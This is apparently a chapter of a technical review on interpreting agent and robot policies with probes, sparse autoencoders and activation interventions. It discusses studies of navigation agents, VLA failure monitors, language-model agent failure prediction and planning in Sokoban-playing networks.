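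Random labels can test whether a probe learns a task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

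| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on real labels, but the large one could have been nearly as accurate on almost any labelling. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognize.

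Two papers question this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task does not resemble language, since the best possible model for it memorizes words and guesses the most frequent label for any new one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74 percent on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. The review by Barez and colleagues still presents selectivity as a standard check, and a large gap between accuracy on the real task and on random labels is reassuring, even if a small one is hard to interpret.

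Policies do not process a fixed vocabulary, so random labels must be assigned according to some other structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run, and states from early positions work more often. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average, so they decode more than position. For a policy, the time step can replace position. The second control would then show that the cart's apparent clock is false, because all labels within a time step are the same and there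 is nothing to decode.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

An agent without vision has to navigate by memory, so its hidden state is a natural place to look for a map. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained such agents in simulated copies of real houses. Each agent receives the coordinates of a goal and senses only its position and heading relative to where it started. Its recurrent network has a memory of 3,072 numbers. In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal in 95 percent of episodes, mostly by following walls, but almost never reached it without memory.

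The agents have no collision sensor, but a linear probe on the memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough to reach 96 percent. A collision can also be nearly computed from the last action and the last two positions, because an agent that collides tries to go forward but hardly moves. The probe therefore shows that the network has put this information into a linear form, but doesn't show that it has discovered something hidden from its sensors.

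Wijmans and colleagues tested whether an agent's memory contained a map by training a separate network to draw a floor plan from that memory at the end of an episode. The plan covered places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path and marked each as free or blocked. They scored it by dividing the overlap between the drawn and true plans by the total area the two cover together. The score averaged 32.5 percent with a trained agent's memory and 12.5 percent with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same paths.

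The plans also reflected what the drawing network had learned about houses. After an agent had walked along one wall, the network often added a second, parallel wall, because houses have corridors. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the memory alone is not sufficient for such predictions. The untrained memory is a good control, since a network drawing from it can learn just as much about houses. But this control doesn't show whether the agent had built a map or had only kept a good record of its route, which the drawing network turned into a map. A network that drew plans directly from the list of visited positions would help to separate these possibilities.

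In another experiment, a second agent started the same journey with the first agent's final memory. Its paths were more efficient, at 85 percent of the ideal compared with 63 percent for the first agent, and it cut out detours. Starting with an empty memory or one from an untrained network gave results 13 points worse. The transplanted memory was equally useful for the return journey, which a plain list of turns would not be. But the second agent had practised with such memories during training, so it was in effect an elaborate probe. The experiment therefore shows that the memory contains good enough information to navigate by, but doesn't establish that the first agent used it to navigate.

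The memory is also selective. Probes for the agent's past positions made larger errors on detours that looped back on themselves than on the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps when they repeated the search in agents with a depth camera. They suggest that a network builds a map only if the task has no easier solution, and that a camera makes an easier solution available.

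### Hard tasks and failing runs

People who run language-model agents want to know early when a run is going to fail, so they can stop it. Published predictors often score 0.85 to 0.94, but these scores pool runs from many tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor could give every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9.

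With ten failures and ten successes, the AUROC is computed over 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 of them correctly because the failure is from the hard task and the success is from the easy one. In another 18, both runs are from the same task, so they tie, and each tie counts as half a correct pair, which adds 9. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the predictor uses no information about a run except which task it came from.

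More generally, if $w$ is the share of pairs from the same task,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}.$$

In the example $w$ is 0.18, but with hundreds of tasks it becomes tiny. It was below 0.0007 in the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, so the pooled score barely measures whether a predictor can tell a failing run from a successful one at the same task. On 80,000 runs by agents built on Llama 3 models, a predictor that used only the failure rate for each task and model had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

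One study fitted linear probes to hidden activations from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which each made ten attempts at the same 500 programming tasks. The probes used activations from several layers after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, they performed at about chance, averaging 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The same activations identified the software project almost perfectly and encoded how long the run had been so far. For Laguna, three simple measures of length had higher pooled scores than the best probe, but they were also at chance within tasks.

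Hidden states may still contain some information about a run's outcome. For Laguna, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more but are compatible with a weaker signal such as 0.53. Predictors based on the agents' visible behaviour also improved as runs went on. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures of weaker models were easier to predict than those of stronger ones. In the researchers' simulations, though, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once the within-task score reached 0.84 to 0.93.

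### Describing single units with decision trees

A probe predicts a known quantity from activations. Wang, Xiao and colleagues did the reverse in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023). For each unit in a small policy, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the unit's output from known facts about the robot's state. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "the pendulum is near upright and turning clockwise". A second model then maps the unit's output back to the most likely rule, so the rule can be inferred even when the robot's true state can't be measured.

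They did this for six kinds of small network on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, running with the simulated HalfCheetah robot, and steering a car from camera images. The trees averaged three to six rules per unit. One HalfCheetah unit followed the phases of the gait, and another was most active when a foot touched down too early or the robot was about to flip forwards. An operator could monitor the second unit for signs of a fall.

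Wang and colleagues also measured whether each rule belongs mainly to one unit. For each rule, they found the two units whose outputs carry the most information about it and calculated the difference between the two amounts. On the driving task, the average difference was 0.39 for a sparsely wired recurrent network and 0.14 for a fully connected one. The rules come from trees fitted to these same units, so the measure has no independent standard of what the policy ought to represent. People also chose the state variables in advance, and each rule covers a single moment, so the rules can't describe anything the robot does over time.

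### Sparse autoencoders

Trees work best when each unit has one role. In large networks, units usually mix several quantities, and a layer may encode more quantities than it has units. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two units, which can be negative, and encodes three facts along directions 120 degrees apart:

| Fact | Direction |
|---|---|
| Gripper near the bowl | (1, 0) |
| Bowl grasped | (−0.5, 0.87) |
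| Arm moving down | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If only "bowl grasped" is true, with strength 2, the activation vector is (−1, 1.73). The first unit responds to all three facts, so its output alone doesn't identify any of them. But the inner products of the vector with the three facts' directions are −1, 2 and −1, and a ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. This works because few facts hold at once. If all three held with equal strength, their contributions would cancel and the vector would be zero.

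A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without labels. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from one direction $u_i$ per feature:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i u_i.$$

Training minimizes $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$, where each $u_i$ has length 1. The second term penalizes having many features active. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

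This produces candidate features that no one had to specify in advance, but each still needs a name. Ahmed and colleagues drew up a list of concepts beforehand. They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90 percent of the times the feature was active, and the feature was active for at least 5 percent of the concept's occurrences. The name had to meet the same standards on new episodes. Because the 5 percent threshold is low, a feature named "bowl grasped" may be inactive during most grasps.

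The method passed several controls on OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters. Individual units, random directions, shuffled labels and the features of an untrained copy yielded no valid names. The method's advantage was smaller in the part of a VLA that produces actions, where some single coordinates already followed the robot's movements.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the technique to a small transformer policy whose task they understood completely. The agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and learns which rule applies from whether its moves are accepted. One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. This opening fits a strategy of trying one rule and switching to the other if the move is rejected.

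Tan and colleagues' overall scores are less clear. For each concept, they grouped all features with a precision of at least 0.8. In the group for the choice of bucket, at least one feature was active every time the concept applied. But the concept applied only 51 percent of the time when any of these features was active, because each feature added its own false positives. They also trained the autoencoder to predict the policy's action scores, so it is unsurprising that its features track the chosen bucket.

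### Predicting robot failures from sparse features

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, with 50 starting positions per task. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6 percent of attempts. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on activations from the first layer, averaged over the image, and fitted a logistic model for each time step to predict the outcome from the previous 40 steps. On 95 held-out attempts, the AUROC was 0.81 with sparse features and 0.80 with the original activations.

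A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues estimated when recovery became impossible by restoring saved simulator states and running the policy four more times from each. Before this point, the sparse features scored 0.71 (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). At an intermediate alarm threshold, the method warned in time for 55 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 25 percent of successes.

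Task difficulty could explain much of this. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12 percent for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80 percent for putting a book in a caddy. Based on the ten published rates, scoring each attempt by its task's failure rate alone would give an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 attempts. The first layer surely encodes which objects are in view, and these identify the task. Elapsed time also inflates the 0.81, because successful attempts end early and most late frames come from failures. When Rogers and colleagues measured accuracy, they allowed for this by comparing it with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome at each time step.

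The same problem affects individual features. For three of the four features most strongly linked to failure, 29 of the 30 attempts with the highest activity were failures, but all 30 came from the moka-pot task. About 26 failures would be expected from a feature that only recognized that task. The fourth feature is more convincing because its 30 attempts came from four tasks. In the moka-pot task, it was active while the arm hung almost still near a pot.

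Ahmed and colleagues tested three VLAs and fitted a monitor to the features they had named. The monitor uses how long each feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. For comparison, they fitted a similar monitor to the full activations.

| Policy and task | AUROC, named features | AUROC, full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
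| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The π0.5 simulations included 77 held-out failures and 88 successes. The researchers had moved objects to make the policy fail more often. In these simulations, the named features gave false alarms in 3 percent of successes, compared with 6 percent for the full activations. The real robot made only 19 attempts at the stove task and 22 at the cups task, and the confidence intervals for both include chance performance.

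The high scores in the table all come from pooled attempts at several tasks, while the low scores each come from a single task, as one would expect if task difficulty contributed to the high scores. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores to recordings with little failure in them. They scored LingBot-VLA only on the opening frames of each attempt, and a person stopped the real robot about two seconds after things went wrong. In failed OpenVLA attempts, about 65 percent of the frames came after the failure had begun. They also cut the OpenVLA data down to the number of attempts they had for the real robot and still got median scores between 0.86 and 1.00. This rules out a shortage of attempts as the explanation, but not the pooling of tasks. Comparing successes and failures within each LIBERO task would show whether pooling raised the scores.

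The monitor does more than measure time. Its named features detected failures 10 to 28 steps after they began, while an alarm that went off when an attempt outlasted 95 percent of successful ones took 49 to 158 steps. The features were less useful for explaining failures. A language model given the record of active features correctly identified the kind of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

### Whether the features are stable

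Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run could find different features. When Ahmed and colleagues retrained theirs on OpenVLA, 81 to 83 percent of the named features reappeared, and 73 percent had the same name. On the real robot, 86 to 100 percent of features with valid names reappeared. These figures cover only features that had already passed a strict test, and most features never get a name.

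Researchers also disagree about how general such features are. Ahmed and colleagues cite Swann and colleagues, who concluded that most features in π0.5 and OpenVLA were memorized, meaning they responded only to particular episodes or scenes. Fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features were general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to averaging the activations over all tokens before training the autoencoder. Their own autoencoder processes each token separately.

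In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) sorted the features of seven robot policies into memorized, reactive and predictive. They used sparse autoencoders because separate probes do not give a common set of features for comparing models. Policies that generate future images before acting had the clearest predictive features. However, features were classed as predictive partly by how closely their directions match the activations a few steps later. In a slowly changing scene, a feature that describes the present would also score well on this measure.

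Choosing between autoencoders is also difficult. Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so researchers rely on indirect quality scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these scores from a widely used collection for language models. Two worsened as autoencoders trained for longer, so an untrained autoencoder would score best on them. At one setting, one of these two scores varied by 23 percent between repeated evaluations of the same autoencoder. Chanin then trained four similar variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those seven only measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. On many of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

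Chanin did not test policies, but the robot studies depend on the same kinds of choices, such as the number of features and how many may be active at once. Before treating one autoencoder's features as parts of the policy, researchers should check that the result holds with other autoencoders.

### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can succeed on information that the policy ignores, as with the brightness of the cart's lamp. A feature can also predict an action yet suppress it when amplified. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found a feature that was active almost only when the policy was about to move the arm in a certain direction. When they held this feature at a high value in simulation, the share of steps in that direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random features. Moving the activations along the directions of linear probes trained on labels would also push the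 arm the wrong way. In OpenVLA, features mostly had the effects their names implied.

A probe finds the direction that best predicts the label in the recorded data. That direction can reflect anything that accompanies the action, including the consequences of a decision made elsewhere in the network. Rogers and colleagues therefore describe their features as markers of success and failure, not causes. To find out what the policy uses, researchers have to change the activations, as some have done with probes for the plans of agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

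If a probe predicts a quantity from a layer's activations better than it can be predicted from the raw observations or an untrained network, and also beats controls with random labels and baselines for task and time, then training has made that quantity easy to read from the layer, at least in situations like those recorded. This is enough for some purposes. An operator who wants a warning that a robot is about to drop a pot needs a correlation that also holds on the robot's next job, but doesn't need to know whether the policy uses the information.

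Failed probes can also be informative. If no probe of any kind could recover a quantity from a complete layer of a feedforward policy, the later layers could not use it either, because all their input passes through that layer. In practice, though, researchers try one or two kinds of probe on limited data, so the failure to find maps in the sighted agents could mean that they have no map or that they have one in a form the drawing network could not learn to decode.

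## Changing activations to test whether the policy uses them

In an intervention, researchers edit a policy's activations while it runs, without changing the observation, and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This tests the causal condition in the definition of an internal model.

### Removing, adding and replacing

Removal, also called ablation, sets some activations to zero or to their average. Addition, often called steering, moves the activation vector in a chosen direction, such as the weight vector of a probe. Replacement, or patching, swaps in activations the policy computed in another situation.

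| Edit | Activation vector | P(right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 5) | 0.88 |
| Remove unit 1 | (0, 0, 5) | 0.50 |
| Remove unit 3 | (2, 0, 0) | 0.88 |
| Add 2 to unit 2 | (2, 2, 5) | 0.50 |
| Replace the whole vector with the one from step 4 | (0, 1, 6) | 0.27 |
| Replace only unit 3 with its value from step 4 | (2, 0, 6) | 0.88 |

If a policy uses a quantity, removing it should disrupt the behaviour that depends on it and leave other behaviour intact. Adding it should shift behaviour in a direction researchers can predict. Replacing its activations with ones from another situation should make the policy act, in that one respect, as it would in that situation. If the quantity is present but unused, like the lamp's brightness, none of these edits should change the policy's behaviour.

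An edit can also change behaviour by disrupting the network, in which case other edits of the same size would change it just as much. For example, an agent with four possible moves that starts moving at random will still make the predicted move a quarter of the time. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length, added in the same place.

A random vector is a lenient control in wide layers. In the gripper policy, at most eight of the last layer's 64 directions affect the output, so a random vector has on average no more than an eighth of its squared length in those directions. A probe's direction could have a larger effect than a random vector merely because it overlaps more with them. A stricter control is to push the activations equally far along the direction for a different quantity and check that each push has its own effect.

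Removing an activation by setting it to zero can also introduce false information. The cart's layer outputs (0, 0, 5) in the middle of the corridor, so setting unit 1 to zero gives the controller a false position rather than no position.

### A plan laid out on the board

The most thorough interventions on a policy concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well although its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. They asked whether the agent plans, meaning that it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

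The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent design from 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Its three layers each store 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares and update them using the numbers at neighbouring squares. The network runs three rounds of updates, called ticks, before each move.

Bush and colleagues probed this memory for two quantities, each with a label for every square:

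- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended. The smallest probes used the 32 numbers at a single square and, with five possible labels, had 160 weights. Larger probes used a three-by-three patch of squares and had 1,440 weights. For comparison, the researchers trained probes of the same two shapes on the raw observation. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, averaged over the four directions.

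| Quantity | Squares the probe sees | Memory, middle layer | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will step | 1 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Where the agent will step | 9 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Where boxes will go | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Where boxes will go | 9 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

A single square of the raw observation shows only what stands there now, so the one-square baseline could hardly succeed. The nine-square baseline is a fairer comparison, but a probe on the memory still does much better. Adding the neighbouring squares barely improves the memory probe, which suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

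The decoded plan also improves with more computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks of computation before it could move. Over those ticks, the decoded plan matched more and more of what the agent later did. Planned routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. In some levels, a short route was replaced by a longer one because the short one would have trapped the agent. In others, two boxes were first routed to the same target before one was rerouted elsewhere.

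Those are selected examples, but one prediction was tested quantitatively on a set of hand-made levels. In each level, the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor with another box and target at its far end. If a plan grows a few squares at a time, the agent should take longer to account for the far box and target when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no steps of standing still when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

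Bush and colleagues also gave the network levels with no agent in them. Nothing could move in these levels, so the decoded arrows could not be forecasts of real behaviour. The arrows still formed routes from boxes to targets, which is consistent with a procedure that connects boxes to targets wherever they occur. In some of these levels, however, the routes vanished after many steps, and the researchers have no explanation. When they added a wall in the middle of an episode, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan only sometimes changed.

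### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. In 200 levels the choice concerned the agent's own path, and in another 200 it concerned the route of a box. (Each set consisted of 25 designs, rotated and reflected.)

At every step, the researchers added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the memory at squares along the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had gone that way. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used vectors from randomly initialized probes, scaled to about the same length.

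| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe (%) | Agent's path, random (%) | Box's route, trained probe (%) | Box's route, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes did better everywhere, though the random ones often worked too. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points for the agent's path. A strong disturbance on the short route may drive the agent off it, whatever the disturbance encodes. Without the random control, all of the 56.2 percent in the first row would have seemed to come from the plan.

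The results of another experiment are harder to attribute to disturbance, because the edits made the agent play better, and damage rarely does that. In 200 levels like those with the blocked corridor, the agent failed every time unless it could pause first. Adding the vector for "the agent will step here" at the corridor's entrance let it solve levels without pausing. Adding a vector for pushing the nearby box aside also worked in the third layer, but in the second layer it did no better than random vectors.

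Bush and colleagues also tracked the agent through its first 50 million training steps. The probes became accurate during the same period that the agent began to benefit from pauses. This timing is consistent with the plans causing the benefit, but many abilities improve together early in training.

### Quantities that decode well and barely steer

The levels with two routes are simple, and most need little foresight. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on a DRC agent that they had trained themselves, using difficult levels from a standard collection. They also edited more precisely. Where Bush and colleagues added a probe's whole weight vector $p$, they made the smallest change to the activation vector $h$ that raises the probe's output to a chosen level $\alpha$:

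$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h).$$

If $p=(2,1)$ and $h=(1,0)$, the probe's output is 2. To raise it to 7, the formula adds $(2,1)$ to $h$, which gives $h'=(3,1)$. If the output is already 7 or more, the formula leaves $h$ unchanged. The intervention also sets the outputs for the competing directions to zero.

| Quantity | F1 score of the probe (%) | Edits that changed the action as intended (%) | Best case (%) |
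|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next box is about as easy to decode as the agent's direction of movement, but editing the activations for either has little effect on the agent's behavior. Only editing the direction of the boxes gives real control. In the best-case measure for directions, the researchers try all three alternatives and count a success if any of them works. They introduced this measure because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would make the level unsolvable, although three attempts also make a success by chance more likely.

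In most cases, once the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent formed a better one and followed it. They had edited the memory only at the square where the agent, box or target stood, so the memory at other squares still held the old plan.

They also found that the agent uses extra computation without being made to. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Making it stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the circles in the opening steps. The decoded plan also improved faster during circles than at matched moments in other episodes.

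### Channels that store the plan and kernels that extend it

In a second study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers instead of using probes. Each channel holds one number per square. They found that 59 of the channels, which they call path channels, store future moves. For instance, a high value at a square in a "down" channel means that a box there will go down. The other 37 mostly represent targets, encode the next action or have no clear meaning.

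They tested this division by deleting what a channel had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute the channel's values from the current observation. This removes stored plans but keeps the values closer to normal than setting them to zero would. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differed in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was still 41.3 percent.

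They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the best-case scores of the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the whole board | 99.7 |
| Channels that hold the next action at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Channels for box movement | 86.3 |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2 |
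| Probe for box movement | 82.5 |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7 |

The top two rows provide little evidence about planning because those channels lie just before the output, so editing them is close to choosing the action by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because a probe also puts weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. The results for agent movement fit this conclusion, but for boxes, the difference between the channel and probe results is about as large as the margin of error.

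Because single channels carry the plan, the researchers could read from the weights how it grows. A kernel is a grid of weights that computes a square's new value from the old values in the three-by-three patch around it. If the kernel from the "right" channel to itself has its large weight on the left-hand neighbour, activity at one square spreads to the next square to the right with each update. The kernel therefore encodes that pushing a box right moves it one square right. A mirror-image kernel extends the route backward from the target. The kernels connecting "right" to "up" or "down" are weaker, so a route goes straight until something stops it.

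Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a route. The same kernels then carry the negative values back along the route and erase it, so that another can grow. The researchers took cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan faded next to a negative value, and made that value positive. The plan then survived 85 percent of the time in channels for distant moves and 49 percent in channels for imminent moves, where negative values also serve other purposes.

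When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the box's square until only one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

If this account is right, the network should prefer whichever route is completed first or most strongly, even if it is longer. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partial routes in memory, of 13 and 7 squares, each lacking its last two squares. The agent took the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the agent took the shorter route. The shorter route is normally completed first, so ordinary play would not show whether the agent prefers routes that are shorter or routes that are completed first.

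Four more networks, trained with different seeds, developed similar channels and kernels. The account doesn't explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan in ways unrelated to which plan is best.

### Where the Sokoban accounts agree and differ

Bush and colleagues saw plans grow from both ends in their drawings, and the kernels explain how that happens. The studies also agree that the plan for the boxes guides behaviour. For the agent's own path, editing with probes succeeded up to 98.8 percent of the time in one study and 20.7 percent in another, but these figures are not directly comparable because they come from different networks and kinds of level. Bush and colleagues also edited many squares at every step and looked at the whole route, while the 2024 study tested single actions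 on hard levels.

It is less clear whether the agent searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and the levels that needed longer pauses were not those on which A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. The 2025 study found rival routes active at once and a mechanism that selects between them, which is closer to the view of Bush and colleagues. But the mechanism compares the strength of activations, which does not reflect the penalty for each step. Erasing a route that hits a wall may count as evaluating its consequences, depending on how strictly evaluation is defined.

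The kernels also make it harder to find an internal model in the activations, because the network's weights encode how a push moves a box. The activations hold the resulting plan, so probing them alone could miss the part of the internal model that concerns actions.

### Removing and stimulating units in other policies

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) set blocks of neighbouring units to zero in policies for three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. Each policy had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. The blocks covered 5 to 90 percent of a layer, and the researchers moved the block along the layer between runs.

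In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer generally made no difference. In the other two tasks, some removals raised the reward. But removing only units 100 to 119 from the first layer made the pole swing-up policy fail. Meyes and colleagues suggest that unaffected policies had spare units or stored the same information more than once, and that units can counteract each other.

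They also suggest that the first layer represents swinging up and the second controls the cart, because damaging the first layer hurt performance on both swing-up tasks and damaging the second hurt performance on both cart tasks. This evidence is weak because the three policies were trained separately, and many other differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern.

*Policy Dissection* was inspired by experiments in which neuroscientists evoked movements in monkeys by stimulating the motor cortex. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) recorded every hidden unit of a policy along with measurements such as speed and turning rate. For each measurement, they picked the unit whose activity had the most similar mix of frequencies over time. They used the delay between the two signals at their main frequency to determine whether to raise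 or lower the unit's output to increase the measurement. They usually chose the size of the change by trial and error.

A person can then press a key to hold the unit's output at a fixed value, which makes the agent turn or slow down. A driving policy was trained in light traffic and tested on 20 new maps with more cars and with obstacles. It reached its destination in 75 percent of the test drives by itself and in 95 percent with a person's help. The person had to intervene for fewer than three steps per drive on average. A four-legged robot that could not see obstacles went 6.6 metres through a simulated forest by itself and 16.9 metres with a person's help.

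Much of this improvement comes from the person, who can see the obstacles and decides when to turn. The results still show that the chosen units can control the movement. Matching frequencies may not have been necessary, since units picked at random or by simple correlation might have worked too.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a policy that guides a mouse to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner, so the policy could have learned to seek either the cheese or the corner. They found eleven channels that track the cheese's position, and they could often steer the mouse to a square of their choice by writing a different position into those channels. Their control was only partial, so the mouse's destination evidently depends on other things as well as these channels. The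 researchers concluded that the policy pursues several goals depending on the context.

Häon and colleagues found concepts such as "slow" in VLA policies, then used them to steer the policies. They picked 10 or 20 units whose weight vectors favour words related to "fast" or to "slow" and held those units' activations at a fixed value. On ten simulated household tasks, OpenVLA's arm moved about 28 percent further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. Both edits used the same number of units and the same strength, so each set serves as a control for the other. We can't tell from this difference whether the "fast" units sped the arm up or the "slow" units slowed it down.

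### Objections and ways to answer them

An edit may create activations that never occur naturally. In the table at the start of this section, adding 2 to the cart's unit 2 gave (2, 2, 5). No observation produces that vector, because the cart can't be left and right of the middle at once. The controller still outputs a probability, but this doesn't show how it handles real positions. Researchers can reduce the risk by making the smallest change that should work, testing a range of strengths, or copying activations from another real situation. Bush and colleagues found that edits failed when they were too weak or too strong, and attribute the failures of overly strong edits to unnatural activations. Copying only part of a vector can still create an impossible combination, so researchers should also compare the edited vector with recorded ones.

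Even a direction that steers the policy reliably may play no part in its normal behaviour. Suppose the cart had a fourth unit, $\max(0, -B)$, which adds to the score for moving right. The lamp's brightness $B$ is never negative, so this unit normally outputs zero and has no influence on the cart's decisions. Setting it to 3 still sends the cart to the right. Something similar may be true of a two-legged robot in the Policy Dissection study. The robot had trained only to move forward, but it did a backflip when the researchers stimulated three of its units.

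Researchers must therefore combine steering with other evidence. The steered direction should vary during ordinary behaviour and predict what the agent does, and removing that variation should impair the behaviour. The fourth unit would fail both tests, whereas the path channels pass because they predict future moves in ordinary play and deleting their stored contents makes the agent fail levels.

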